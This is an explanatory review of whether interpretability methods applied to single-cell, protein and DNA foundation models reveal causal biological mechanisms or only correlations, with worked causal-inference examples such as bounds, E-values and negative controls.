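Attention seems to overlap more with properties of individual genes than with correlations between pairs, so co-expression may not fully describe it. Adjusting for the two genes' average activity, variance and zero counts removed about 76% of attention's above-chance score against TRRUST in K562 cells, but only 9% of correlation's. Adjusting for the correlation between the two genes left 97% of the signal in Geneformer's late layers.

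Mixing cell types can also hide regulation or create correlations that look like it. Two genes that are active only in neurons will correlate across a whole brain sample even if neither affects the other. Kendiukhov proposes grouping similar cells before scoring links between genes, which improved the recovery of known links by up to 1.85 times in brain data. The preprint's methods describe these scores as correlations, so the gain may not show that attention itself improves.

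### Features and circuits

Attention is only one part of a transformer, so regulatory knowledge might lie elsewhere. *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (Kendiukhov, 2026) describes sparse autoencoders trained on every layer of both models, which yielded 82,525 features from Geneformer and 24,527 from scGPT. Kendiukhov compared the 20 genes that activated each feature most strongly with databases of pathways, protein interactions and regulatory links. About 52% of Geneformer's features and 31% of scGPT's overlapped with a known group of genes more than chance would explain. One Geneformer feature, for example, responds to genes involved in cell division. Genes in the same pathway are often active together, so a model that had learned only co-expression could also contain such features.

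To look for regulation, Kendiukhov compared Geneformer's features in 20 cells from each of 100 knockdowns with its features in unaltered cells. At least one feature changed in 92 of the knockdowns, so the model's activations did reflect that something had happened to the cells. For the 48 knockdowns of transcription factors listed in TRRUST, he tested whether the features that changed contained more of the factor's known targets than chance would explain. Only 3 of the 48 factors (6.2%) passed, below the 30% he had set as his criterion for success.

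Those autoencoders had trained only on K562 cells, which might have limited what their features could represent. Kendiukhov trained new ones on immune, kidney and lung cells as well, and 5 of the 48 factors passed. None of the original three was among them, which suggests that many of the matches were accidental.

He concludes that Geneformer itself is the limiting factor. But the second test rules out only one of the other explanations. TRRUST lists only a fraction of the real links, and each knockdown changed only 2.5 features on average, so there were few chances for a match. It would help to know how many of the 48 factors would pass if the test used measured changes in gene activity from the same small samples. If few did, the 6.2% would be weak evidence about the model.

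In *Causal Circuit Tracing Reveals Distinct Computational Architectures in Single-Cell Foundation Models* (2026), Kendiukhov disabled one feature at a time and recorded which features changed in later layers. In the main Geneformer run, 120 starting features produced 52,116 links. Among links where both features matched known biology, 53% joined features that shared a category. One chain ran from DNA damage to a halt in cell division, much as it does in real cells. But a feature in an early layer need not represent an earlier event in a cell.

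To compare the links with cells, Kendiukhov turned them into predictions about pairs of genes, using the top ten genes of each feature. He then checked whether knocking down the first gene of each pair moved the second in the predicted direction:

- The direction was right for 56.4% of 282,250 pairs, compared with 50% for coin flips.
- The correlation between the predicted and measured strength of the effects was 0.038, where 0 means no relation.
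- For 36 of 599 knocked-down genes, the predicted targets responded more often than other genes at the 5% significance level. About 30 would pass by chance.

Even the 56.4% may overstate the agreement. In most links, disabling one feature weakened the other, so most predictions were presumably decreases. If 80% of the predictions and 60% of the measured changes were decreases, and the two were unrelated, their directions would still agree in 56% of cases (0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4).

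The method produced 975,369 gene pairs that passed Kendiukhov's filters, and only 0.15% matched an established interaction. Someone using microscope AI would look for discoveries among the rest, but the knockdown results give little reason to expect many.

The resemblance between these circuits and known biology may also be partly due to selection, because Kendiukhov started with 30 features per layer chosen for their clear biological labels. In *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (Kendiukhov, 2026), he traced all 4,065 features that were active often enough in one layer. Of the 20 with the most links, 8 had no biological label. He also amplified features while Geneformer processed data from immature cells. All three features that he tested in the last layer shifted the model's output slightly towards the pattern of mature cells. He calls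 this causal evidence about cell state, but the experiment tested only how the features affect the model's output.

Kendiukhov is the only author of all these studies, and most of them use the same models, the same K562 screen and TRRUST. Their agreement is therefore not independent replication, since one flaw in the shared data or processing could affect them all. The embedding tests by Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues are independent and point the same way, but they evaluate forecasts, not attention or circuits.

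### A simulated network with known links

Nobody has a complete list of the regulatory links in a real cell. Rezaei Jafari, Lazard and colleagues (2026), in *Attribution-Based Diagnostics for Single-Cell Foundation Models*, avoided this problem by simulating cells with 128 genes and a regulatory network that they had specified in full. A matrix A records how strongly each gene directly raises or lowers each of the others. If the vector γ is the push that a perturbation gives to one gene, its effects on the other genes are

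direct effects = Aγ

total effects = −A⁻¹γ.

The second formula gives the change in activity once the system has settled, when Ax + γ = 0. It includes effects that travel through other genes. For example, suppose gene 1 regulates gene 2, gene 2 regulates gene 3, and each gene passes on half of its own change. Lowering gene 1 by 1 unit then lowers gene 2 by 0.5 and gene 3 by 0.25, although gene 1 has no direct link to gene 3.

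The researchers pretrained scGPT from scratch on 8 million unaltered simulated cells. They then combined it with the State architecture and trained the two together on more unaltered cells and a million altered ones, so the training included many interventions, covering all 128 genes. To find out what the model had learned, they used layer-wise relevance propagation, an attribution method that works backwards from an output to the inputs.

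One of their readouts measured how much credit a gene's ordinary activity received for the predicted activity of each other gene. This is the closest equivalent to reading regulation from how the model processes an unaltered cell. The readout recovered direct links modestly better than chance, and at most one of 999 rewired networks scored as high (p = 0.001). But it did not show whether a link raised or lowered the target gene's activity, and it did not match the total effects.

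Another readout, the credit given to the input that specifies which gene to perturb, matched the true network about as well as the model's predicted changes did. The changes measured directly in the simulated cells matched the network much better than any readout, so a researcher with the perturbation data would have learned more by analysing those data than by inspecting the model.

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues then simulated the usual situation in biology, where researchers know only some of the links. For each perturbation, they took the six genes that changed most and revealed only which of these were direct targets. They counted how many of these targets appeared in each readout's top 20. Every readout beat a control with randomly chosen targets and another that shuffled the perturbations, but none did significantly better on the real network than on rewired ones. The readouts had ranked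 strongly changed genes highly whether they were direct targets or had changed for other reasons.

An analyst who used only the two easier controls would have reported that the model had learned the network. The same risk applies to comparisons with TRRUST, which is also incomplete. The study covers one model and a simple simulated system, so it shows how such a test can mislead but not how much regulation real models contain.

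Attribution worked better for a question about association. Applied to models that classify real blood and brain cells, it picked out established marker genes far better than ranking genes by activity did. A marker gene helps identify a cell type, but it need not regulate anything in the cell.

### Telling regulation from co-expression

A stronger test would use pairs of genes that co-expression cannot tell apart. Biologists could choose pairs that correlate equally strongly in unaltered cells and have similar average activity and variance, then knock down each gene in turn, using only knockdowns that the model had never trained on. If knocking down one gene changed the other's activity in only half of the pairs, a readout based on co-expression would do no better than chance at picking out that half. A readout that had captured regulation would pick out those pairs and identify which gene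 is the regulator in each.

A knockdown can change a gene's expression through several intermediates, so to show that a link is direct, biologists would also need to show that the transcription factor binds near its supposed target. The readout should then score better on the true links than on rewired ones.

Kendiukhov suggests including perturbation data in pretraining, so that the objective rewards predicting the effects of interventions. A model trained that way might pass these tests, and its knowledge of causes would come partly from the perturbation experiments. That knowledge would be most useful if it carried over to genes and cell types that nobody had perturbed.

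*Toward trustworthy virtual cells*, a roadmap for such models, warns that a model can predict a response correctly while attributing it to genes that merely vary with the true causes. But it also describes the ProteinTalks project, in which researchers measured proteins in cells after many perturbations and used SHAP values to identify the gene AKR1C3 as a likely contributor to resistance. When they knocked the gene down, the results supported this role.

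## What have models of protein and DNA sequences revealed about mechanism?

Models of protein sequences have revealed more about mechanism than the single-cell models have. Using only sequences from many species, researchers have worked out which parts of a protein touch when it folds. Laboratories had already determined the shapes of enough proteins to check the answers.

### Positions that change together

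A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, so positions far apart on the chain can end up side by side. Proteins that descend from the same ancestor usually fold into similar shapes, although many of their amino acids differ. Biologists line up such a family in a table called an alignment, with a row for each protein and a column for each position.

When two positions touch, a mutation at one can weaken the contact and a mutation at the other can restore it, so the two columns of the alignment correlate. Weigt, White and colleagues (2009), in *Identification of direct residue contacts in protein-protein interaction by message passing*, describe a family of bacterial proteins that bind in pairs, with position 86 of one copy touching positions 106 and 108 of the other. In one member of the family, position 86 has a negative charge that attracts a positive charge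 at position 108. In another, positions 86 and 106 both have flat rings, which stack together.

Mutations arise separately at the two positions, and natural selection removes many of the proteins in which the two amino acids no longer fit together. Neither amino acid causes the other. The correlation is a selection effect, like the one created by the laboratory filter that discarded cells in which the states of two genes did not match. Here, though, biologists want to learn about the filter, because it shows which combinations of amino acids work.

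### Direct and indirect correlation

Positions that do not touch can also correlate. Suppose A touches B, B touches C, and A and C are linked only through B. If each position is treated as a number that follows a bell curve, and A and B correlate at 0.5, as do B and C, then A and C correlate at 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Ranked by correlation, A and C would place above a real contact elsewhere in the protein with a correlation of 0.2.

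The partial correlation measures what remains between A and C when B is held fixed:

(r_AC − r_AB × r_BC) / √((1 − r_AB²)(1 − r_BC²)) = (0.25 − 0.25) / 0.75 = 0.

For a whole protein, an analyst can do this for every pair at once by writing the correlations as a matrix and inverting it. An entry of zero in the inverse means that the two positions have no direct link:

| Pair | Correlation | Entry in the inverse matrix |
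|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.5 | −0.67 |
| B and C | 0.5 | −0.67 |
| A and C | 0.25 | 0 |

Such chains are common in real proteins. *Disentangling Direct from Indirect Co-Evolution of Residues in Protein Alignments* (Burger and van Nimwegen, 2010) found them across all protein domains and concluded that they explain many, if not most, of the correlations between distant positions.

### Direct coupling analysis

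Amino acids are categories, not numbers, so Weigt and colleagues used a model that gives a probability to every possible sequence:

P(a₁, …, a_L) = (1/Z) exp( Σ e_ij(a_i, a_j) + Σ h_i(a_i) ).

The term h_i is the preference of position i for each amino acid, and e_ij is the direct coupling between positions i and j. Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. The researchers fitted the simplest model that reproduces how often each amino acid occurs at each position and each pair of amino acids at each pair of positions. They then ranked the pairs of positions by *direct information*, which measures how strongly two positions would be associated if only their own coupling linked them. The method is called direct coupling analysis.

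They applied it to 2,546 pairs of bacterial proteins, in which one protein senses a change and the other responds. They then measured the distance between 408 pairs of positions using a solved structure of two related proteins bound together. The ten pairs with the most direct information were all within 6 ångströms of each other (0.6 billionths of a metre). When the researchers instead ranked the pairs by mutual information, a measure of association that does not separate direct from indirect links, the second-ranked pair was wrong, and the share of correct pairs soon fell to between 30% and 40%.

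Morcos, Pagnani and colleagues (2011), in *Direct-coupling analysis of residue co-evolution captures native contacts across many protein families*, made the method at least a thousand times faster. In their approximation, the couplings are the sign-reversed entries of the inverse covariance matrix, as in the example of A, B and C. They tested 131 protein families, ignoring pairs of positions close together on the chain because those are near each other anyway. On average, 84% of the 20 highest-ranked pairs were contacts. For half of the structures, they could list at least 52 pairs before accuracy fell below 70%, compared with 5 using mutual information. Neuwald and Altschul (2018), in *Statistical investigations of protein residue direct couplings*, used a different statistical test to confirm the link between couplings and contacts in 30 large groups of proteins.

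Some of the apparent errors turned out to be informative. In a protein that forms a ring of seven copies, 3 of the top 20 pairs were far apart within one copy but within 5 ångströms across neighbouring copies. In another family, 7 of the top 20 pairs were far apart in one protein's structure but touched in a relative that had folded differently. Researchers who look for a reason behind every miss will find some by luck, but Morcos and colleagues also counted how many misses were contacts between copies. Across 21 families with such contacts, about half of the top pairs that did not touch within a copy touched between copies.

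One miss, in the enzyme FosA, resembled world B. Two strongly coupled positions are more than 14 ångströms apart within a single molecule, but FosA works as a pair of molecules, and in the pair both positions touch the same manganese ion. Morcos and colleagues think the ion produces the coupling. An alignment contains only amino acids, so the method cannot adjust for the ion.

### Why proteins are a favourable case

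Inverting the matrix removed the false link between A and C only because the data included B. An alignment records every position in the protein, so the middle position in a chain of contacts is nearly always in the data. Contact also has no direction, so there is no need to tell cause from effect.

Evolution is also close to an experiment. Mutations arise largely without regard to whether they help, and proteins that fail tend to disappear, so the surviving sequences contain evidence about what mutations do. An atlas of unaltered cells contains far less evidence of this kind, because few of its cells have lost a regulator. Rodriguez Horta and Weigt (2021), in *On the effect of phylogenetic correlations in coevolution-based contact prediction in proteins*, cite work that used models of this kind to predict the effects of mutations and to design artificial proteins that function. Making and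 testing a new protein is an intervention, so it provides stronger evidence than a match with known structures.

The evidence covers only what evolution selected for. An enzyme may need to withstand an industrial process that no organism has faced, and its relatives' sequences would provide little information about which mutations would help.

### Shared ancestry

Related proteins are not independent samples. Suppose an ancestral protein gave rise to two lineages, and positions 10 and 90 both happened to mutate early in one of them, with no effect on the protein. If each lineage has 1,000 living descendants that kept their lineage's amino acids at these positions, the two positions will correlate perfectly across the alignment's 2,000 rows because of a single coincidence. Ancestry is a confounder that is not recorded in the alignment, and uneven sampling of species gives some lineages more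 weight than others.

Dietler, Lupo and Bitbol (2023), in *Impact of phylogeny on structural contact inference from protein sequence data*, simulated how shared ancestry affects contact prediction. They started with one sequence of 200 positions with known contacts, then copied and mutated it over 11 generations to produce 2,048 descendants. The highest-ranked false contacts were mostly between positions that had both mutated early. Direct coupling analysis was less affected than mutual information. In one setting with strongly related sequences, its share of correct contacts was 28% higher, or 17% higher with a common correction applied to both methods.

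The researchers explain that ancestry mainly affects the largest components of the covariance matrix, and inverting the matrix shrinks them. In other words, many positions carry traces of the same ancestry, so holding the other positions fixed partly holds ancestry fixed.

Rodriguez Horta and Weigt measured how much of the problem remains in real proteins by building alignments that kept the ancestry but had no coevolution:

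1. Shuffle the amino acids within each column. Each position keeps its mix of amino acids, but every link between positions disappears.
2. Keep swapping entries within columns, favouring swaps that bring the differences between each pair of proteins closer to the original ones. The shuffled proteins then appear to be related in the same way as the real ones.
3. Run direct coupling analysis on the real and shuffled alignments and compare the couplings.

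Across 60 families, the strongest couplings occurred only in the real alignments and nearly all were contacts, so ancestry cannot explain the best predictions. But couplings between positions that do not touch were about as strong in the real alignments as in the shuffled ones, so ancestry could account for most of the false contacts further down the list. The researchers estimated that a method that completely removed the effect of ancestry could get more than 90% of the first 100 predictions right, compared with about 70% now. This is a best case, because they used the known structures to calculate it.

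Shared ancestry can also lead to correct predictions. Many species have several versions of two interacting proteins, and biologists want to know which version of one binds which version of the other. *Correlations from structure and phylogeny combine constructively* (2021) found that in a natural dataset, couplings between positions that do not touch were enough to predict the partners, largely because partners share an evolutionary history. Correct predictions of partners therefore do not show which positions touch.

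### What protein language models encode

Protein language models such as ESM-2 learn from the sequences of many protein families at once, without alignments. Information about which positions touch helps them predict hidden amino acids, because the amino acid at one position limits the options at the other.

*From conservation scores to language models*, a 2026 review, reports that in some attention heads up to 63% of the strongest attention weights link amino acids that are close together in the folded protein, compared with 1.3% expected by chance. Up to 51% point to binding sites, compared with 4.8% by chance. The review cautions that these patterns do not prove that the model uses the structure to make its predictions.

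*Protein language models learn evolutionary statistics of interacting sequence motifs* (2024) examines ESM-2 more directly, by changing the amino acids in the input and recording how the model's predictions change at every other position. The resulting table, called a categorical Jacobian, gives a coupling for each pair of positions, much as direct coupling analysis does. Calculating it requires no solved structures, so the couplings come from what ESM-2 learned from sequences alone. As the paper's title suggests, ESM-2 has learned which patterns evolve together. That knowledge could support accurate contact predictions without any representation of the forces that fold a protein, just as a network can predict orbits without Newton's law.

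Sparse autoencoders have yielded more varied features. *Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC* (2026) describes 16,384 features from one layer of a 6-billion-parameter model. GPT-5 agents described each one and labelled 2,984 as binding sites for other molecules, 3,096 as structural motifs and 1,189 as related to catalysis. These labels are hypotheses, and Joshi and colleagues' warning about such descriptions applies. Checking features against measured shapes would depend less on a language model's judgement, and *Interpreting Latent Protein Language Model Features with Geometric Annotations* (2026) compares features of a small ESM-2 model with the local geometry of proteins.

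A study of nanobodies, which are small antibody fragments, comes closer to what microscope AI is meant to do. *Mechanistic interpretability of fine-tuned protein language models for nanobody thermostability prediction* (2026) trained a protein language model further to predict the temperature at which nanobodies unfold, then extracted sparse features from it. Features associated with high temperatures picked out known stabilisers, such as the sulphur bonds that tie parts of the chain together, as well as amino acids that nobody had identified as stabilising. These amino acids are candidates for laboratory tests, since they could be common in stable nanobodies only because the nanobodies' ancestors had them. Interpreting the features also took experts a lot of manual work.

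### From DNA to gene activity

Models of DNA also contain recognisable biology. *Toward the Explainability of Protein Language Models* (2025) reports that sparse features of Evo 2, a DNA language model, correlate with exons and introns (the parts of a gene that cells keep in or cut out of its RNA) and with sequences that transcription factors bind. But doctors who find a variant in a patient's DNA want to know whether it raises or lowers a gene's activity, which is a question about the effect of an intervention. Contact prediction doesn't involve this kind of question, because a contact is either present or absent and has no direction.

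Sequence-to-function models take a stretch of DNA as input and predict measurements such as the activity of nearby genes. Most learn from the reference genome, a single standard human sequence. *Personal transcriptome variation is poorly explained by current genomic deep learning models* (Huang and colleagues, 2023) tested four of them on 421 people with both DNA and gene activity data. The models could explain differences in activity between genes, but did poorly at explaining differences between people in the activity of the same gene. For the limited set of genes where they detected an effect of people's variants, they often got its direction wrong. *Benchmarking of deep neural networks for predicting personal gene expression* (Sasse, Ng and colleagues, 2023) found the same weakness in data on 839 people, and traced it to the models' poor grasp of how short sequence patterns combine.

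An alignment contains thousands of versions of each protein position, whereas a reference genome contains one version of each gene. Drusinsky, Whalen and Pollard (2026), in *Deep-learning prediction of gene expression from personal genomes*, point out that models trained on the reference get no examples of variation at any location. They have to infer the effect of a change by comparing different genes, which differ in many other ways.

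An invented example shows how the direction can go wrong. Suppose that half of all genes have a strong enhancer, a distant stretch of DNA that raises their activity from 2 to 10. A short sequence M next to a gene lowers its activity by 1. M occurs next to 80% of the genes with an enhancer and 20% of the others, perhaps because highly active genes more often need a brake. The averages are then:

- With M: 0.8 × 9 + 0.2 × 1 = 7.4
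- Without M: 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 2 = 3.6

A model that failed to recognise the enhancers would learn that M goes with higher activity, and would predict that damage to a person's copy of M makes the gene less active, when it would actually make the gene more active. The enhancer is a confounder, and the model can adjust for it only by recognising it in the DNA sequence. He, Palamuttam and Danko (2025) note in *Training deep learning models on personalized genomic sequences improves variant effect prediction* that existing models have trouble with distant enhancers, and are better at predicting how a variant changes features close to it.

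This weakness doesn't show up in the usual scores. *Disease relevance and replicability of deep learning gene expression prediction* (Zhang, Tasaki and colleagues, 2026) found that the models score well largely because they distinguish genes that are on from genes that are off. If half of all genes average 0 and the other half average 8, each with a standard deviation of 1, a model that predicted only which half a gene belonged to would have a correlation of 0.97 with the truth. It would predict no differences among active genes, which matter more for many diseases.

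### Tests on measured variants

AlphaGenome, a Google DeepMind model published in January 2026, takes in a million letters of DNA and predicts thousands of kinds of measurement, from gene activity to how RNA is spliced. To score a variant, researchers run the model on the sequence with and without it and compare the outputs. *Advancing regulatory variant effect prediction with AlphaGenome* (Avsec, Latysheva et al., 2026) reports that the model matches or beats the best earlier models on almost all of its tests of variant effects. This is progress, but beating other models does not show that AlphaGenome predicts whether a variant raises or lowers a measurement reliably enough to use for a patient.

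The way a variant's score is calculated determines whether it can reveal that a model predicted the wrong direction of effect. *AlphaGenome-enabled analysis of non-coding regulatory variants underlying RHD expression with wet-lab validation* (2026) uses the logarithm of the ratio between the two predictions, which is negative when the model predicts that the variant lowers activity. *Massively parallel characterization and predictive modelling of neuronal regulatory variation* (2026) uses its own models and scores variants by the absolute difference. If a variant lowers activity by 0.5 and a model predicts a rise of 0.5, the absolute score matches the size of the effect exactly, even though the predicted direction is wrong. An absolute score can therefore help find variants that affect activity, but it cannot show whether they raise or lower it.

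Another approach is to train on many people's genomes, so that the model sees the same gene with different variants. Drusinsky and colleagues did this with the model Variformer. The extra training improved predictions for people the model had not seen, but not for genes it had not seen. So Variformer seems to have learned which variants go with higher or lower activity of particular genes, more than general rules about how DNA controls genes. A study by He and colleagues got more encouraging results from training on other measurements of the genome, matched to the DNA of the people who supplied the samples. Predictions of variant effects improved, and the improvement lasted when the researchers adapted the models to new cell types and new kinds of measurement.

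Indirect correlation is also a problem in personal genomes. People inherit neighbouring variants together, so a harmless variant can correlate with a gene's activity because it usually occurs alongside a variant that changes that activity. *Personalized gene expression prediction in the era of deep learning* (2026) describes older linear models that rely entirely on such associations and can predict activity from known variants but predict poorly from new ones. If two variants always occur together, researchers cannot tell which one affects activity however many genomes they collect, and the inverse matrix used for proteins does not exist. They can find out in the laboratory by changing one variant at a time.

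## What can be checked before running an experiment?

Laboratories can't test every readout by changing one gene or variant at a time, so researchers have to choose which ones to test. Some don't need an experiment because their intended use doesn't depend on causes.

### When a correlation is enough

A diagnosis or forecast needs only a correlation that will still hold for the next patient, but a treatment has to act on a cause. Suppose X is a substance in the blood and Y is a disease. A blood test for X would be equally accurate in worlds A, B and C, because 80% of people with the substance have the disease in each. A drug that removed the substance from everyone would cut the disease rate from 50% to 20% in world A but have no effect on the rate in B or C.

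In January 2026, Prima Mente and Goodfire reported a marker for Alzheimer's disease that they had found by inspecting a model. Prima Mente had built Pleiades, a 7-billion-parameter model of human DNA and its methylation (chemical tags that help control which genes are active). The company's researchers used Pleiades to detect Alzheimer's from DNA fragments floating in the blood, training a classifier on samples from 81 people, about half of them diagnosed with the disease. *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* describes how Goodfire, which studies the internals of neural networks, then examined the model. Probes showed that Pleiades encoded the length and methylation of each fragment. Using a sparse autoencoder and an attribution method, Goodfire traced most of the classifier's performance to nine features, all of which closely tracked fragment length.

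Earlier research had linked Alzheimer's to methylation but not to fragment length, so the researchers tested the link to fragment length without the network. They built a logistic regression from 11 measures of fragment length and applied it to 25 people from another group of patients and controls. It scored an AUROC of 0.78, compared with 0.55 for a similar classifier based on methylation. With only 25 people, the 95% interval for fragment length runs from 0.56 to 0.95 and overlaps the interval for methylation, so the advantage is uncertain.

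Goodfire's website summary, *Life Sciences*, calls its result on DNA fragment length the first major finding in the natural sciences to come from reverse-engineering a foundation model. The research article is more careful. It warns that fragment length may track the disease itself or may only correlate with confounders, and that the methods can't tell real biology from an artefact of data collection. It doesn't claim that changing the fragments would help patients, and it leaves open whether the genes near the informative stretches of DNA play a causal role.

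A diagnostic test could still be useful even if the fragments were a by-product of the disease. But confounding matters for diagnosis too, because it can make a correlation unstable. For example, if the patients' samples had been stored differently from the others, the marker would fail in a clinic that stored all samples alike. Testing the marker on larger groups from many clinics would check for this without intervening on the disease.

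How common a disease is also affects what a positive test means. Suppose 80% of people with a disease test positive, as do 20% of people without it. In a study where half the people are ill, 80% of those who test positive have the disease. In a group of 1,000 people with 50 ill, 40 ill people and 190 healthy ones would test positive, so only 17% of the positives would have the disease. The AUROC would be the same in both groups.

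The Picower Institute at MIT says that another model, FINGERS-7B, has identified markers of Alzheimer's before symptoms appear, and that it predicts how interventions such as a change of diet would affect an individual. Accuracy on new patients would support the claim about markers, but the claim about interventions also needs causal evidence.

### What the records allow

When the intended use is a treatment, the first step is to state exactly what the readout is supposed to show. "X activates Y" could mean many things. A testable version would be that switching X on in every cell of a certain type, instead of off, raises the share of cells with Y active by a certain amount:

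effect = P(Y=1 | do(X=1)) − P(Y=1 | do(X=0)).

The records limit the possible effect of X on Y even without any assumption about causes. In the running example, the share of cells with Y active must lie between 40% and 90% if X is on everywhere, because the records don't show how Y would respond to turning X on in the half of cells where it is off. By the same reasoning, the share lies between 10% and 60% if X is off everywhere. The effect therefore lies between 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2 and 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8.

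The econometrician Charles Manski published bounds of this kind in 1990. *Bell's Inequality, Causal Bounds, and Quantum Bayesian Computation* (2026) notes that for an outcome between 0 and 1, the range of possible effects is always 1 wide and includes zero. The bounds can therefore never show that X has an effect. According to *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023), the statistician William Cochran tried the idea in 1953 on surveys with missing answers, but gave it up because the results were often very conservative.

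The bounds can still show that a model is wrong. *Causal Falsification of Digital Twins* (Cornish, Taufiq et al., 2023) uses them to test simulations that predict how a real process, such as a patient's illness, responds to interventions. Cornish and colleagues explain that observational data cannot certify such a simulation without strong assumptions, such as no hidden confounding. But if switching X on lowered Y by 0.3 in a simulation, the simulation would contradict the records, whatever the hidden causes. They also extended the bounds to sequences of treatments and used intensive-care records to test a program that simulates human physiology.

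Assumptions narrow the range, and *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) recommends reporting how much each one contributes. Two assumptions that hold in all three worlds give these results:

| Assumptions | Range of the effect |
|---|---|
| None | −0.2 to 0.8 |
| Switching X on never switches Y off | 0 to 0.8 |
| Also, cells with X naturally on are at least as likely to have Y active as the others would be under the same setting of X | 0 to 0.6 |

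The last range runs from 0, the true effect in worlds B and C, to 0.6, the true effect in world A. Reporting a single number from within that range requires a further assumption.

### Candidate explanations

The next step is to draw every causal graph that could plausibly have produced the correlation. For two genes X and Y, X may affect Y, Y may affect X, a hidden cause may affect both, or the way cells were selected may have created the correlation. Several of these may be true at once. Outside knowledge, such as the order of events, rules out some of these graphs.

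Researchers can check for selection by asking what a case needed to enter the records and whether X and Y could have affected its inclusion. If a laboratory kept the cells its quality filter rejected, researchers can add them back and recalculate the correlation to see how much of it the filter created.

### How strong a hidden cause would need to be

Researchers can't adjust for a common cause that nobody recorded, but they can calculate how strong it would have to be. The strength depends on two links. Let *a* be how many times more common some value of the hidden cause is among cells with X on than among cells with X off. Let *b* be how many times more likely Y is at one value of the hidden cause than at another. Ding and VanderWeele (2015), in *Sensitivity Analysis Without Assumptions*, proved that a hidden cause can account for an observed risk ratio of at most

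a × b / (a + b − 1).

In the running example, Y is active in 80% of cells with X on and 20% of the others, which is a risk ratio of 4. If the two links are equally strong, each must be at least

4 + √(4 × 3) ≈ 7.5.

This number is now called the E-value. If one link is weaker than this, the other has to be stronger. In world B, the hidden coin U is 1 in 90% of cells with X on and 10% of the others, so *a* is 9. Y is active in 87.5% of cells where U is 1 and 12.5% of the others, so *b* is 7. Together, these links can account for a ratio of up to 63/15 = 4.2, just enough to explain the observed ratio.

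Ding and VanderWeele applied the formula to an early study in which smokers had 10.73 times the risk of lung cancer. Ronald Fisher had suggested that a genetic factor might cause both smoking and cancer. Even if the factor's links to smoking and to cancer each had a risk ratio of 10.73, smoking would have to multiply the risk by at least 1.91. For the factor to explain the whole association, both ratios would need to be about 21.

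The E-value doesn't show whether a strong enough cause exists. VanderWeele and Mathur (2020), in *Developing best-practice guidelines for the reporting of E-values*, decline to set a threshold for a large value and advise comparing an E-value with the strength of known confounders. They add that if several confounders are missing, even a large E-value is weak evidence of causation. A risk factor with a ratio of 7.5 would be unusually strong in many studies of disease, but in a sample that mixes neurons with other cells, two genes active only in neurons would have much stronger links to cell type.

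The E-value also does not assess explanations other than a hidden common cause. In world C the risk ratio is 4 because Y causes X, and a laboratory filter can produce the same ratio.

### Outcomes that X cannot affect

A hidden cause of both X and Y often affects other variables too, so researchers can check them for signs of it. One check uses a negative control outcome, a variable that X cannot affect but that shares the suspected source of bias with Y. If X correlates with this variable, the correlation must come from something other than an effect of X.

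Suppose biologists know that X cannot affect a third gene, Z, and that Z matches U in 80% of cells in world B. Z would then be active in 74% of cells with X on (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2) and 26% of cells with X off. In world A, where nothing links X to Z, Z would be active in half of the cells either way. Comparing Z's activity with X on and off distinguishes world B from world A only because the biologists already know that X can't affect Z. The comparison would not distinguish A from C if Z had no link to either gene.

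X may still affect Y even if X and Z are correlated, since a hidden cause and a real effect can coexist. The correlation may also have a different source from whatever distorts the relation between X and Y. Penning de Vries and Groenwold (2023), in *Negative controls*, point out that selection or measurement error can produce a false alarm. A lack of correlation can also mislead, because two biases may cancel out or the hidden cause may not affect Z.

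Researchers can't verify from the data that a negative control shares the bias of interest, so they have to argue that it does. Bots, Schultze and colleagues (2026), in *Negative controls and how to use them*, cite a review in which only 4.3% of 184 papers using negative controls explained why the control should share the bias. They advise deciding before the analysis what will count as a null result.

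Another approach uses many negative controls to estimate how often a method goes wrong. One team studied whether a tuberculosis drug causes liver injury, and compared the result with those for 37 drugs they believed do not cause it. Researchers could test a readout method in the same way by applying it to many pairs of genes known not to affect each other. If the method reported links for 30% of these pairs, any new link it reported would need other support.

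The Alzheimer's marker passed a related test. The combined classifier, which used fragment length, methylation and cell types, scored only 0.51 on a dataset of people with and without Parkinson's disease. This suggests that the classifier doesn't simply detect any brain disease. The result doesn't rule out a fault in how the Alzheimer's samples were collected, because the Parkinson's samples might not share that fault.

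### Experiments already done

Biologists may already have switched off the gene in question, or a closely related one, and published the results. Those results are the best evidence available before a new experiment, provided that the model didn't train on them or, if it is a language model, on text describing them. The readout should predict them better than a simple baseline, such as the average response to all knockdowns.

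Existing experiments can help even if none of them involves X. Suppose a method lists 100 links and published knockdowns cover 20 of them. If the knockdowns confirm 5 of those 20, about a quarter of the other 80 might also be correct. That estimate assumes the 20 are typical, but biologists tend to study genes they already expect to matter.

Agreement between methods adds evidence if the methods have different weaknesses. For example, adjusting for cell type fails if there is another hidden cause, while comparing people who inherited different variants fails if a variant affects the outcome by another route. If each method reports a false link for 20% of unconnected pairs, and their errors are unrelated, both will report one for only 4% of those pairs. Combining attention, attribution and sparse autoencoders on one network doesn't reduce false links in this way, because all three depend on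 what the network learned from the same records.

Some hidden causes would escape all of these checks. If U affects only X and Y, no negative control can reveal it, and if nobody has altered X or a similar gene, there is no earlier experiment to consult. When both are true, researchers have to intervene.

### Choosing the intervention

Researchers can use the remaining graphs to choose an experiment, since each graph implies a different result for some intervention. In the running example, switching X on distinguishes world A from the others, and switching Y on distinguishes world C. If only B and C remain, switching X on would not tell them apart.

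If all three worlds remain possible, the choice of experiment depends on how likely each one is. Suppose researchers give world A a probability of 50%, world B 40% and world C 10%. Switching X on would show whether world A is real, which provides 1 bit of information because the odds are even. Switching Y on would show only whether world C is real, which provides about 0.47 bits on average because the researchers already doubt it. The choice also depends on the purpose of the experiment. A company that wants to raise Y with a drug that activates X only needs to know whether world A is real, so it should switch X on even if world C is more likely than world B.

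With more variables, a well-chosen intervention can settle several questions at once. Suppose that X and Y are independent among cells with the same value of Z, and that no hidden cause or selection is involved. Three graphs remain:

| Graph | After setting X | After setting Z |
|---|---|---|
| X → Z → Y | Z and Y change | Only Y changes |
| Y → Z → X | Nothing else changes | Only X changes |
| X ← Z → Y | Nothing else changes | X and Y change |

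Setting Z distinguishes all three graphs, while setting X leaves two of them possible.

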